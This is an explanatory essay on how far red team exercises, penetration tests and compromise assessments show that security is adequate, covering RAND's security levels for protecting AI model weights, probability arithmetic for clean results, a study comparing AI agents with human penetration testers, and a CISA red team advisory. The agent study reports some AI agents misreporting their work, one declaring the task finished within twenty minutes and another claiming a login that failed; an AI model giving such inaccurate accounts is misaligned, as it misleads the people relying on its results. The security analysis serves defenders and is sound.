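# Red teaming and compromise assessments as evidence of whether security is adequate

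## What evidence is missing when no breach is seen, and which tests are meant to supply it?

Red teaming, in computer security, means attacking an organisation with its permission to learn how well its defences work. A compromise assessment searches an organisation's systems for signs that somebody has already broken in. Banks, governments and technology companies pay for both, mostly to find and repair weaknesses. The results also bear on the harder question of security adequacy, which is whether the defences would hold against a stated class of attacker, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. An organisation can meet every requirement on a security checklist and still have inadequate security in this sense.

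Most organisations learn from breaches whether their security is adequate. Criminals lock a company's files and demand a ransom, or customers' records turn up for sale, and the managers conclude that they spent too little. Investigators then trace the attackers' route, so the managers also learn where to spend next. This is an expensive way to learn, but the lesson is hard to misread, and managers don't need a theory of what attackers can do.

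### Theft that leaves the original in place

An organisation may not learn from experience that it has been spied on, because copying a file leaves the original in place and usable. Unless a monitoring system recorded the copying and someone looked at the record, the organisation will have noticed no more than one that was never robbed. Theft of card numbers usually comes to light anyway, because the stolen numbers are used and the charges appear on bank statements, but an intelligence service has every reason to hide the effects of its theft as well.

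Years without a detected theft are weak evidence of good security if most thefts go unnoticed, as some invented figures show. Suppose an organisation with poor security has an even chance of a theft in any year. If it would notice every theft, its chance of detecting none in ten years is about one in a thousand, so an organisation with that record can reasonably conclude that its security is not so poor. If it would notice only one theft in fifty, its chance of detecting none is 99 per cent in any one year and about 90 per cent over ten. An organisation with perfect security would certainly detect none, so ten years without a detected theft barely help to distinguish poor security from perfect security.

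Managers are still likely to treat a decade without a visible breach as some evidence that their security is adequate. Security costs money and slows people down every day, while the thefts it prevents never appear in the accounts. If a company drops a precaution and nothing visible follows, the next cut looks safer than the first one did. The organisation can come to believe that weak security is enough, and nothing may ever happen to correct that belief.

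Unseen theft is, almost by definition, hard to measure, and the best public evidence of its extent is testimony. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect AI models from theft. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, but it comes from the people best placed to know. RAND also writes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. It cites an earlier RAND study of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists), which is better evidence of how long flaws stay secret than of how long intruders go undetected. RAND's inference still seems sound that anyone who estimates the threat from detected operations alone will set it too low.

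### When it pays to wait for the attack

Böhme and Moore (2010) showed in *The Iterated Weakest Link* that learning from breaches can be rational, though it can look like negligence. In their model, the defender does best by leaving some known gaps open, waiting to see which ones attackers use, and closing those.

The model is a game played in rounds. In the worked example, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns a 5 per cent return. There are 25 ways to attack it, and each has its own countermeasure at a price the defender knows. The attacker knows what each attack would cost, but the defender has only estimates. The lowest estimate is $15,000, and each one after it is $1,000 higher. A parameter σ (sigma) sets how widely the true costs scatter around these estimates. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable, and a successful attack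 costs the defender $25,000. The defender may then add countermeasures before the next round.

If the defender knows what each route would cost an attacker, the best plan is to block eleven routes at the outset. No attacks follow, because the twelfth route would cost an attacker $26,000, more than the $25,000 at stake. If the defender is unsure of these costs, the best plan depends on whether it can invest again later.

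| Uncertainty (σ) | Best number of defences with a single chance to invest | Rounds with an attack | Best number of defences at the start, with later chances | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender with a single chance to invest buys a little extra protection when slightly unsure, but buys no protection at all when very unsure, because the money would probably go to the wrong places. A defender who can invest again later starts with fewer defences as uncertainty grows and uses attacks to find the gaps. At σ = 1, this second defender is attacked more often but gets a return on security spending of 52.8 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for the single-chance defender, because less of the money goes on defences that nobody would have tested.

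Böhme and Moore's real-world example is payment cards in Britain. When banks there replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. They had not foreseen how fast criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. Many banks then began issuing devices that check the PIN for online payments. Cloning a card gives no sign that it has happened, but the banks could still adjust their defences after each round of attacks because every fraud ended as a loss on somebody's account, sorted by type and country.

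The model includes only the defender's own costs, so waiting may be the right choice for a company but not for the public harmed by its breaches. In the model, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more countermeasures early if they require a large upfront investment.

Espionage poses a deeper problem because, in the model, an attack costs the defender $25,000 but also reveals the weakest link. An invisible attack causes the same loss without revealing the link. At σ = 4, the patient defender would put up seven defences, see no attack, add no more, and keep losing money through the same gap round after round. A defender who knew that attacks would never be visible would be back in the table's single-chance column. The best private plan there, at that level of uncertainty, is to put up no defences, because defending is worthwhile only if attacks show the defender where the weakest link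 is.

Whether a defender can learn from attacks also depends on how much each one takes. In the example, one attack takes a fortieth of the asset's value, so the defender can fix the weakness and still protect the rest. Someone who copies a secret has all of it after the first success, and fixing the weakness afterwards does not undo the loss. An organisation that guards such a secret therefore needs to find its weakest link before a theft reveals it.

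### Staged attacks and searches

Two kinds of test can supply the missing evidence. In a staged attack, people authorised by the organisation try to do what a thief would do, which provides evidence of whether someone could get in. In a hunt, analysts examine the traces that activity leaves on computers and networks for signs that someone is already in.

The mildest staged attack is the penetration test, an authorised and usually short attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in an agreed set of systems. *Red Team* (2024), a set of guidelines from the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), compares it point by point with a red team exercise. According to the guidelines, penetration testers look for as many weaknesses as they can within a limited scope, and everybody concerned knows about the test. They do not try to deceive staff or enter buildings.

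A red team exercise is an authorised attack on the whole organisation with a goal, such as making a large unauthorised transfer of funds. The attackers need one path to that goal, not a full list of flaws, and they may go through people and premises as well as software. Only a small working group knows about the exercise, so that the defenders react as they would to a real attack. ABS wants it to run against live systems for the same reason. The organisers may also give the attackers access or knowledge that a stronger attacker could have obtained alone, which ABS calls concessions.

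Adversary emulation is a red team exercise that copies the recorded behaviour of a particular attacker group. ABS defines all red team exercises as imitating real attackers, and some writers use the two terms interchangeably. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because emulation has a specific weakness. Analysts can record only behaviour that somebody has detected, so even a faithful copy of a spy service's known operations leaves out whatever that service has kept hidden.

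In threat hunting, analysts search for intruders that automated alarms have not reported. They start from a hypothesis about what an intruder might be doing and check it against the records. A compromise assessment is broader and has a fixed end. CyberDefenders' *What Is a Compromise Assessment?*, a glossary entry from a company that trains security analysts, describes it as an investigation in which analysts assume a breach and look for proof. Companies typically run one after a break-in at a similar company or a leak at a supplier, or before a merger. The report should contain a verdict, the evidence for it, and a frank statement of what the investigators could not examine.

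| Test | Who does it | How long it takes | What comes out | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | In-house or hired testers | Usually days or weeks | A list of weaknesses in the agreed systems | Which flaws here could an attacker use? |
| Red team exercise | In-house or hired attackers, under a director who knows the organisation | Four to six months for complex scenarios at a large bank, preparation included | An assessment of how well the defenders prevented, noticed and handled the attack, with a plan of improvements | Could someone reach this asset, and would we notice? |
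| Adversary emulation | The same, with analysts who study the chosen group | Much the same | The same, for one group's known methods | Could this group reach it? |
| Threat hunt | The organisation's own analysts, or hired ones | Continuous, or in repeated rounds | Leads, new alarms and sometimes an intruder | Is someone inside, doing what we suspect? |
| Compromise assessment | Threat hunters and forensic investigators | A set period, often repeated every quarter | A verdict, a timeline of any intrusion and a list of blind spots | Has anyone broken in, and are they still there? |

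The two families of test can disagree without either being wrong. A red team may break into an organisation that no real attacker has ever targeted, and a hunt may find no intruder in a network that is easy to break into. The red team's result is more useful to an organisation that wants to know whether its security is adequate, since it concerns attackers who have not come yet. An organisation that fears it has already been breached needs the results of a hunt.

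The two tests also differ in how far their results can be checked. The red team logs what it did and when, so the organisation can compare that log with the defenders' own reports and see what they missed. This provides something close to the evidence that is missing when a theft goes unnoticed, although the attackers are hired and work within limits of time, law and ethics that no spy observes. A hunt has no such record to check against, and its reach depends on what the organisation happened to record beforehand. CyberDefenders points out that thirty days of logs and a year of logs can be used to answer different questions, and that almost none can be answered from a computer with no recording software. When a hunt finds an intruder, the finding is hard to dispute. A clean result, meaning a hunt that found no intruder or a staged attack that failed, is much harder to interpret.

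### Two meanings of red teaming

Companies that develop AI models also use the term "red teaming" for employing people to provoke a model into harmful or unintended behaviour, for instance by talking it into giving dangerous instructions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier systematic review by other researchers, which covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming and found that the two communities work mostly apart. None of the security papers described a team that exploited an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning systems or searching for software flaws, which is how a security team begins.

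Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming and security red teaming to merge, because an attacker takes the weakest route, whether that is through the model or the software around it. Opponents reply that AI systems are fundamentally different from ordinary software, and that borrowed procedures would hold AI red teaming back. For now, the two activities yield different evidence. A company may spend months trying to make its model misbehave and learn nothing about whether an outsider could steal a copy of it. From here on, "red teaming" means security red teaming.

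### Model weights and the RAND scale

Such a theft targets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers need enormous amounts of computation and data to produce them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who has the weights does not have to train the model. The thief still needs computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. The stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The defender has two advantages. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, so moving them is conspicuous, and most people who use a model never need to read the file.

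RAND counts one permanent leak of a model that ranked among the best then available, and possibly a second. The reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and the public heard of both leaks because copies appeared online. The count would not include a theft of the same files if the thief had kept quiet.

To say which thieves a developer should worry about, RAND sorts operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind them. The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do anything that an OC3 operation can. Because RAND classifies operations and not countries, the same state may run many OC4 operations and a few in OC5. Five security levels match the five classes:

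- SL1 should stop amateurs (OC1): hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 should stop most professional opportunists (OC2), who make a moderate effort or have no particular target in mind.
- SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), among them disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies (OC4), which can mount more than a hundred a year.
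- SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5), which launch only a handful.

RAND defines its highest security level more cautiously than the others. It says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but only that one "could plausibly" claim to do so at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A lack of visible evidence about the most capable attackers would produce roughly this pattern, since amateurs and criminals get caught often enough for experts to compare what they have seen.

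The classes also shift with technology. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive skills far more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from AI help. A test that imitates an amateur attacker from 2024 therefore understates what amateurs can do now, so any finding that security is adequate needs a date.

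Each level on the scale has a definition and a benchmark. The definition states that a given class of attacker would probably fail. The benchmark lists the measures that RAND's experts estimated to be the minimum for the level, such as encryption, guards and limits on who may access the weights. An auditor can confirm that these measures are in place, but testing is needed because their presence doesn't show that the attacker would fail. RAND calls judging which real systems meet the requirements challenging and even controversial.

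The benchmarks require more demanding tests at each level. SL1 requires only internal reviews, and SL2 adds mandatory reviews by outsiders. At SL3 the developer needs continuous penetration testing, frequent compromise assessments and an elite external red team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and a brief that includes insider threats. SL4 requires testers with experience of intelligence agencies, attempts to extract the weights, and ongoing compromise assessment of every device with access. At SL5 the developer must also search its own systems for zero-days.

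## What does a test that finds nothing show?

A developer that meets RAND's testing requirements will eventually see an elite team spend months attacking it without reaching the model weights. Whether this shows that the developer's security is adequate, even just against attackers no better than the team, depends on how likely the team was to find a way in if one existed. The failed attack does not show how likely that was.

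### Why nobody can observe security

On the strictest view, no clean result can show that a system is secure. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but a period without break-ins doesn't show that it is secure, because it may have a flaw that nobody has used yet. No number of years without a break-in can refute the prediction that an attack will succeed, unless the prediction includes a date. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that a thief will eventually guess it.

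The asymmetry makes a claim that a defence is necessary unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could prove it wrong. The counterexample would have to be a system that lacks the defence and is still secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. By contrast, one successful attack refutes a claim that a set of defences is sufficient.

Herley infers that security advice can only grow, because a new attack is a reason to add a countermeasure but no observation is a reason to drop one. The resulting list may be impossible to follow. For example, someone who used a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

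Herley considers several ways around the problem and finds that none of them works. If an organisation defines security as meeting a list of goals, an auditor can check that it meets them, but an attacker may use a method that the list doesn't cover. A mathematical proof of security relies on assumptions about what attackers can do. A successful attack reveals that the designers underestimated attackers, but nothing reveals that they overestimated them, so the organisation goes on paying for protection it doesn't need. The claim that a measure merely improves security is no easier to refute. Seeing no benefit from the measure doesn't refute it, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks.

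The argument applies differently to the definitions and the benchmarks on RAND's scale. A system that meets the definition of SL3 has sufficient security against a crime syndicate, so if a red team of that strength keeps getting in, that is evidence that the system doesn't meet it. The SL3 benchmark instead lists measures as necessary. A red team can show that those measures are not enough, but a test that finds nothing can't show that any of them is unnecessary.

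Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is inadequate, because anyone can dismiss a clean result by saying that the attacker was not motivated enough. A claim that ten named specialists with six months and one employee's laptop will fail to copy the weights is much better, because the specialists can try. If they fail, the result supports a claim about those people and that period. Extending it to a foreign intelligence service requires assuming that the service is no more capable than the specialists.

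The argument also depends on people recognising a bad outcome when it happens. Herley notes that otherwise no statement about outcomes could be refuted. Espionage poses this problem because its victims may not notice it. Staged attacks help even on Herley's strict terms, because the attackers report what they reached.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that scientists cannot prove a theory true but can make progress by refuting false ones. The paper proposes improving security claims the same way, through counterexamples, so a claim that survives a serious attack stands until someone finds a better attack. But Popper denied that surviving a test makes a theory more probable, and managers need to know what is probable to set a budget. Herley still regards probabilistic approaches as very useful in practice, because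 real attackers have limited knowledge and need resources to change their methods.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

A test that finds nothing cannot prove that there is no way in, but it can justify a lower estimate of the probability that one exists. How much lower depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the test would have found a weakness if one existed.

In an invented example, 100 of 200 organisations have an open path to their most valuable asset, so an organisation picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of having one. A tester who finds open paths 80 per cent of the time examines all 200, finds the path in 80 organisations and misses it in 20. Those 20 get a clean result, as do the 100 with no open path, so an organisation with a clean result still has a 20 in 120 chance, or about 17 per cent, of having an open path. If the tester finds open paths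 only 10 per cent of the time, 90 of the organisations with an open path get a clean result, and the chance is 90 in 190, or about 47 per cent, which is barely lower than the 50 per cent before the test.

In general, if π is the chance of an open path before the test and d is the detection probability, the chance after a clean result is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

The formula assumes that the tester never reports a path that does not exist. If an organisation repeats the test with five weak testers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the path, all five miss it 59 per cent of the time, and five clean results bring the chance of an open path down to about 37 per cent. If the testers share a blind spot, so that the other four miss whatever the first one misses, the last four tests add no information. About sixteen independent clean results from weak testers would match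 one from the strong tester.

| Tests, all with clean results (illustrative) | Chance of an open path before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| One tester who finds 80% of open paths | 50% | 17% |
| One tester who finds 10% | 50% | 47% |
| Five testers who each find 10%, independently | 50% | 37% |
| Five testers who each find 10% and share one blind spot | 50% | 47% |
| One tester who finds 80% of open paths | 90% | 64% |

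The last row shows how much the starting estimate matters. An organisation that began with a 90 per cent chance of an open path probably still has one after the strong tester finds nothing. The starting estimate should be at least that high against the most capable states, because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

The chance that a test finds a weakness also depends on which attacker the organisation has in mind. A team may find 80 per cent of the paths that a criminal gang could use but 10 per cent of those open to an intelligence agency. A clean result is then good evidence that security is adequate against the gang, but very poor evidence that it is adequate against the agency. If the report states only that the team found nothing, readers may apply the result to both.

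A clean result is also better evidence against many open paths than against one. If an organisation has ten open paths and a tester has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each, the tester will miss all ten 35 per cent of the time. If there is only one, the tester will miss it 90 per cent of the time. An attacker needs only one path, so a clean result is weakest when an organisation has already fixed almost everything.

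The same arithmetic applies to a hunt, which looks for an intruder instead of an open path. Without records from the relevant computers, a hunt has almost no chance of detecting an intruder, so a clean result barely changes the odds that one is present.

### When the red team always wins

A successful break-in can be nearly as uninformative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team is so good that it would break into 99 per cent of organisations with poor security and 95 per cent of those with good security. An organisation that put its chance of having poor security at 50 per cent before the test should raise it only to 51 per cent after the team breaks in. It has learned of one real path that it can close, which may be worth the fee, but very little about how its security compares with anyone else's or how much more it needs.

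If the red team wins again a year later by a different path, the company still learns little about whether one more improvement would stop the team or whether no improvement it could afford would be enough. RAND's experts disagreed about this for the most capable states. Managers who keep losing may reasonably stop treating the exercise as a measurement and use it only to find things to repair.

A test is most informative when its outcome is in doubt beforehand. An organisation that always loses can make the outcome less predictable by setting a weaker team the same task. If the weaker team fails and the stronger one succeeds, the organisation knows roughly where its security stands between the two, though the weaker team's failure is uncertain evidence, as any clean result is. The organisation can also consider how long the attackers took, what concessions they received and whether the defenders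 noticed the attack. Success after five months one year is a very different result from success after five days the next.

### How long to keep testing

Tests cost money, so an organisation also has to decide when to stop testing. Böhme and Félegyházi (2010) addressed this in *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* by adding penetration tests to Böhme and Moore's game, in which a defender waits for attacks to reveal the weakest link.

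If one unit in the paper stands for $1,000, the asset is again worth $1 million, each successful attack costs $25,000, and each countermeasure costs $1,000 a round. The defender may now buy a test at the start of every round, which costs $500 in the main example. The test has probability p of revealing the weakness the attacker would use next, and if it does, the defender closes it. The attack then follows as in the original game, and the defender closes the weakness it reveals before later rounds.

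Suppose a defender starts with ten weaknesses that attackers can profit from. Without tests, attackers use one in each round, and the defender suffers ten attacks. If every test succeeds, the defender closes two weaknesses in each round, one because of the test and one because of the attack, so the attacks stop after five rounds. The defender avoids $125,000 in losses. The tests cost $2,500, and the defender pays $30,000 more for countermeasures because it puts them in place earlier, which leaves a net gain of $92,500. If only half the tests succeed, closing all ten weaknesses takes about seven rounds.

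Böhme and Félegyházi prove that a defender who starts testing should continue until the system is secure. Each successful test saves the defender one attack, but the defender then pays for a countermeasure in rounds when it would otherwise have had none. Earlier tests add more of these rounds, so they are worth less. In the example, the first test is worth $14,500 to the defender and the fifth is worth $22,500, so a defender who finds the first test worth buying should buy the rest. But Böhme and Félegyházi cite a warning by Arkin, Stender and McGraw that decision makers often stop after an initial round of tests, because finding some problems gives them a false sense of security.

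A defender with access to tests also spends part of its budget on information instead of protection. It starts with fewer countermeasures and uses tests to find out where it needs more. In the paper's examples, testing raises the return on security spending by as much as 50 percentage points. As the defender becomes less certain about the attackers' costs, this benefit first grows, then shrinks and levels off. If a test costs ten times as much as a countermeasure, testing can lower the return on each dollar, although the defender's total profit may still rise.

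The rule to continue until the system is secure works only if the defender can tell when it is secure. In the model, attackers strike in every round in which a profitable weakness is open, and the defender always notices, so one round without an attack proves that the system is secure. The model also assumes that countermeasures never fail and that the list of weaknesses never changes. Those are ordinary simplifications, but the defender can use the stopping rule only because attacks are visible. A company worried about espionage has no such signal, so it would have to stop when its tests stopped finding anything, which means relying on clean results.

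The conclusion changes further if the testers do not know how to look for some weaknesses, because those will survive any number of tests. The model assumes that the next test may find a weakness that the last one missed. If p is 50 per cent, the chance of missing the same weakness five times in a row is about 3 per cent, so repeated testing eventually finds everything. But suppose that the chance of an open path is 50 per cent and that the testers do not know how to look for half of all open paths. Even unlimited tests that found nothing would then lower the chance only to 33 per cent.

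A spy's attack would not reveal such a weakness either, although an attack in the model would. Tests would find nothing and the defender would detect no attacks, so the defender would stop testing while the thefts continued. Spending more on the same testers would not help, because the defender would need testers who look for different things.

### How much one tester finds

Good evidence of how likely a tester is to find an existing weakness requires several testers to attack the same systems separately, which few organisations would pay for. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in twelve sections. Seven sections were open to the internet, and the other five could be reached only through the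 university's private connection. The university scanned the network for weaknesses every month and set deadlines for fixing them.

The researchers recruited ten professionals, most of whom had certificates in offensive security or a record of discovering serious flaws in widely used software. They paid each person $2,000, provided an ordinary student's access rights and allowed up to ten hours of active work over four days. They also had several AI agents, which are programs that let a language model plan and carry out a task by itself, test the same network. They built one of these agents, ARTEMIS, for the study. It has a supervising model that assigns jobs to other models working in parallel, and a separate component that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models from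 several companies. Each version ran for sixteen hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

The score for each valid finding combined its severity with how hard it was to discover and exploit. Testers who verified a flaw without exploiting it scored lower.

| Rank | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
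| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 5 | Professional 5 | 7 | 7 | 68.4 |
| 6 | Professional 3 | 7 | 7 | 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 8 | Professional 8 | 4 | 4 | 53.0 |
| 9 | Professional 9 | 6 | 5 | 48.0 |
| 10 | Professional 10 | 6 | 6 | 39.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 12 | Professional 6 | 4 | 3 | 26.4 |
| 13 | Professional 7 | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
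| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The ten professionals found 49 different flaws in total. Each found between 3 and 13 of them, or 6 to 27 per cent, and the average was about 14 per cent. Even these percentages are too high as estimates of detection probability, because the 49 include only the flaws that at least one of the ten found, and nobody knows how many the network contained.

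The professionals' findings overlapped little. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, which account for about a fifth of all the valid human findings, but the published list of findings implies that about forty of the 49 flaws had a single finder. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next find will be new at the share of finds so far that were of flaws found only once, which here is more than half. The estimate is rough because testers do not pick flaws at random, but it suggests that most of the flaws an eleventh professional found would have been new.

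If the university had hired the best of the ten and repaired everything on that person's list, at least 36 known flaws would have remained. If the same person had then returned and found nothing, that result would have provided very little information about those 36.

Each of the ten professionals found only a small share of the network's flaws, but every one found at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system or an administrator's rights. Each tester's probability of detecting that someone could get in somewhere was therefore close to 100 per cent on this network. Attackers always win against a network like this, so the fact that all ten got in would not distinguish it from a somewhat better one. It is more useful to know that even the lowest-ranked professional got in within ten hours.

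The mixed version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, but would have come third on the number of valid findings. The software around the model mattered a great deal. GPT-5 ranked seventh in ARTEMIS, eleventh in OpenAI's Codex and last in CyAgent, a simpler research agent. Codex reported the task finished in under twenty minutes. Two other agents refused the task and a third stalled early, so all three found nothing. A university that had relied on one of these three would have received a clean result from a test that had no chance of finding a vulnerability.

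The agents also complicate Herley's asymmetry, because their reports of insecurity were often wrong. A reported flaw proves insecurity only after someone has reproduced it. Almost half the submissions from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were invalid or duplicates. In one case it reported logging in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page.

Several features of the study limit how well its numbers apply to other tests. An ordinary penetration test lasts one or two weeks, longer than the tests in the study, so it should find more. The university's technicians knew about the study and allowed actions that they would normally have blocked, which made the testers' work easier. The network also had 8,000 varied machines, so testers could look in many different places, whereas testers attacking a small, closely guarded system would probably overlap more in where they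 looked.

The agents' ranking is already dated. By September 2026, *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) was evaluating an autonomous testing agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than any in the university study. Automated testing can also be cheaper. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and the mixed version $59, compared with $60 for a professional, so an organisation using the GPT-5 version could buy about three times as many hours of testing for the same money. The value of the extra testing depends on whether it keeps missing the same flaws.

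### Whether testers miss the same things

The university study contains one clear case of a shared blind spot. Six of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a server managed through a web page. An older server of the same kind had the same flaw, but modern browsers would not load its page, and all ten people missed it. If each person had an independent 60 per cent chance of finding the flaw on the older server, all ten would miss it only about one time in ten thousand, so their misses were plainly not independent. They had different training and methods but all depended on similar browsers. Both versions of ARTEMIS, which work through typed commands, found the flaw.

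People also found flaws that ARTEMIS missed. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical screen. ARTEMIS, which handles such screens badly, reported some minor faults in the same system and moved on. Lin and colleagues then chose four of the flaws it had missed and gave it hints of varying detail. With help, it found each of the four at least once. When the hints were vague, it tended to report other, lesser flaws and seldom found the target. It could exploit these flaws but did not recognise where to look. People have similar lapses. One of the strongest professionals noted a promising server early on, planned to investigate it later and never went back, while other participants reported the flaw in it.

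Some misses are therefore due to chance, and repeating the test helps with those. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repetition helps, using three practice applications in which security researchers had identified 108 flaws. Having a list of known flaws made it possible to measure directly what share each agent found, which was impossible on the university network. The list still needed regular correction. One application came from a set of puzzles that normally have a single secret to capture, but it turned out to contain 20 separate flaws.

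No configuration found all the flaws in a single run. The researchers ran each one three times, with no memory of the earlier runs, and merged the results. Merging nearly doubled the share of flaws found by Strix, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the same software can miss different flaws in different runs. Three runs that each found 40 per cent of the flaws would together find 78 per cent if their misses were independent, but still 40 per cent if they always missed the same flaws. The gains varied widely between configurations, however. A second agent using the same model accumulated so many false reports that its merged result scored worse than its average single run on a measure that penalises them. An organisation therefore cannot assume, without checking, that three runs provide as much evidence as three independent tests.

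Repeating a test helps less in finding flaws that its method is bad at detecting. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on one medical records system of nearly four million lines of code. Two were manual, with testers either working through a planned list of checks or exploring freely. The other two were automated scans, one of the running system and one of its source code. Each method found flaws that the other three missed. Scanning the source code found the most flaws, but free exploration found more of the severe ones. The manual methods were also at least comparable to the automated ones in flaws found per hour, so the case for automation was weaker than the total suggests.

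In a 2010 comparison by Doupé and others, which Elder and colleagues also cite, eleven automated scanners found some types of flaw reliably but not others. A twelfth scanner of the same sort would add little evidence about the types that these scanners detect poorly. As in the five-tester example, an organisation could easily mistake the clean reports for independent evidence.

Combining people and AI agents looks more promising than adding more of either. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that AI agents did better than people at forensic puzzles, which involve recovering evidence from damaged or altered files, and at codes and ciphers. People were better at working out what a compiled program does. Competition puzzles are tidier than real networks, but these results are consistent with those from the two servers at the university, where each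 kind of tester found something the other missed.

These comparisons can only reveal a blind spot if at least one tester in the group does not share it. The older server would have counted as secure if the study had included only human testers. The same problem is harder with zero-days, because the value of a clean result then depends on how often two people searching separately find the same flaw. If that is rare, every available tester may miss the one flaw an intelligence service has found.

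## What have published red team exercises found, and did the organisations fix it?

Testers miss many flaws, but in most of the exercises published by governments and regulators, they found enough to break in. Many of the flaws were ordinary, and some had already been recorded, so the exercises also show whether organisations fix the weaknesses they learn about.

### Five months inside a federal agency

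The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the US government's civilian networks, and the law lets it look for weaknesses in them without asking or warning the agency concerned. In early 2023 its red team began an unannounced attack on a large civilian agency. CISA published an account in July 2024, as advisory AA24-193A, without naming the agency. The exercise lasted about eight months. For the first five, the team imitated a capable foreign state and tried to take control of the agency's network and find routes into other networks. It spent the last three working with the agency's defenders.

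The team gained two separate footholds. One gave it complete control of a group of servers running Solaris, an older operating system, and months of access to sensitive applications and databases. The team could not move from those servers into the agency's Windows network because it had no valid passwords for that network. The other foothold, on one employee's workstation, led to control of the whole Windows network, including the agency's most sensitive systems. From there the team also reached a machine at another government organisation. CISA notes that ordinary tests rarely cover routes between organisations, because the networks have different owners and legal agreements make such testing difficult.

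After about five months, the defenders still had not discovered the team, so the team told them it was there. A real spy might have had a much longer dwell time, meaning the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. The team had even tried to attract attention. Once it had reached its first goals, it switched to a wider and often cruder range of methods, and it left the system logs in place for the defenders to find.

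The agency detected some of the red team's activity. Security software caught several of the team's tools, but staff did not always check its alerts. System administrators noticed odd behaviour on the Solaris servers and investigated for weeks without telling the security operations centre, which monitors for attacks. The red team noticed the investigation and moved its tools. When a fault in one tool sent 8 gigabytes of traffic over the network in an afternoon, the monitoring software did not flag it. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the fifth month the records of the team's arrival had probably expired.

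CISA also found that the defenders were used to catching the agency's in-house red teams, which relied on particular methods. An attacker using different methods got past nearly all of their alarms. The earlier exercises had taught the defenders to catch those testers, so their successes were poor evidence that the agency's security was adequate.

The team had entered the Solaris servers through a known flaw that already had a fix, and it promptly told its few trusted contacts inside the agency. The agency took more than two weeks to install the fix, which was its first repair, and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. At about the same time, code for exploiting the flaw became public. CISA found that an unknown outsider had also exploited the flaw, but does not say where.

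The agency did much more once the team began working with its staff. It removed over 30 per cent of its service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, and changed the passwords on more than 85 per cent. It also rebuilt groups of faulty servers from scratch. The team did not tell the defenders where its tools were, so the defenders had to develop their own ways of finding them. CISA reports that the defenders became measurably quicker at responding to known methods and uncovered activity they had previously missed. This is good evidence that they learned, but they knew that a red team was inside and talked to it every week. A second unannounced attack would have been a better test of whether they would notice the next intruder, but CISA does not report one.

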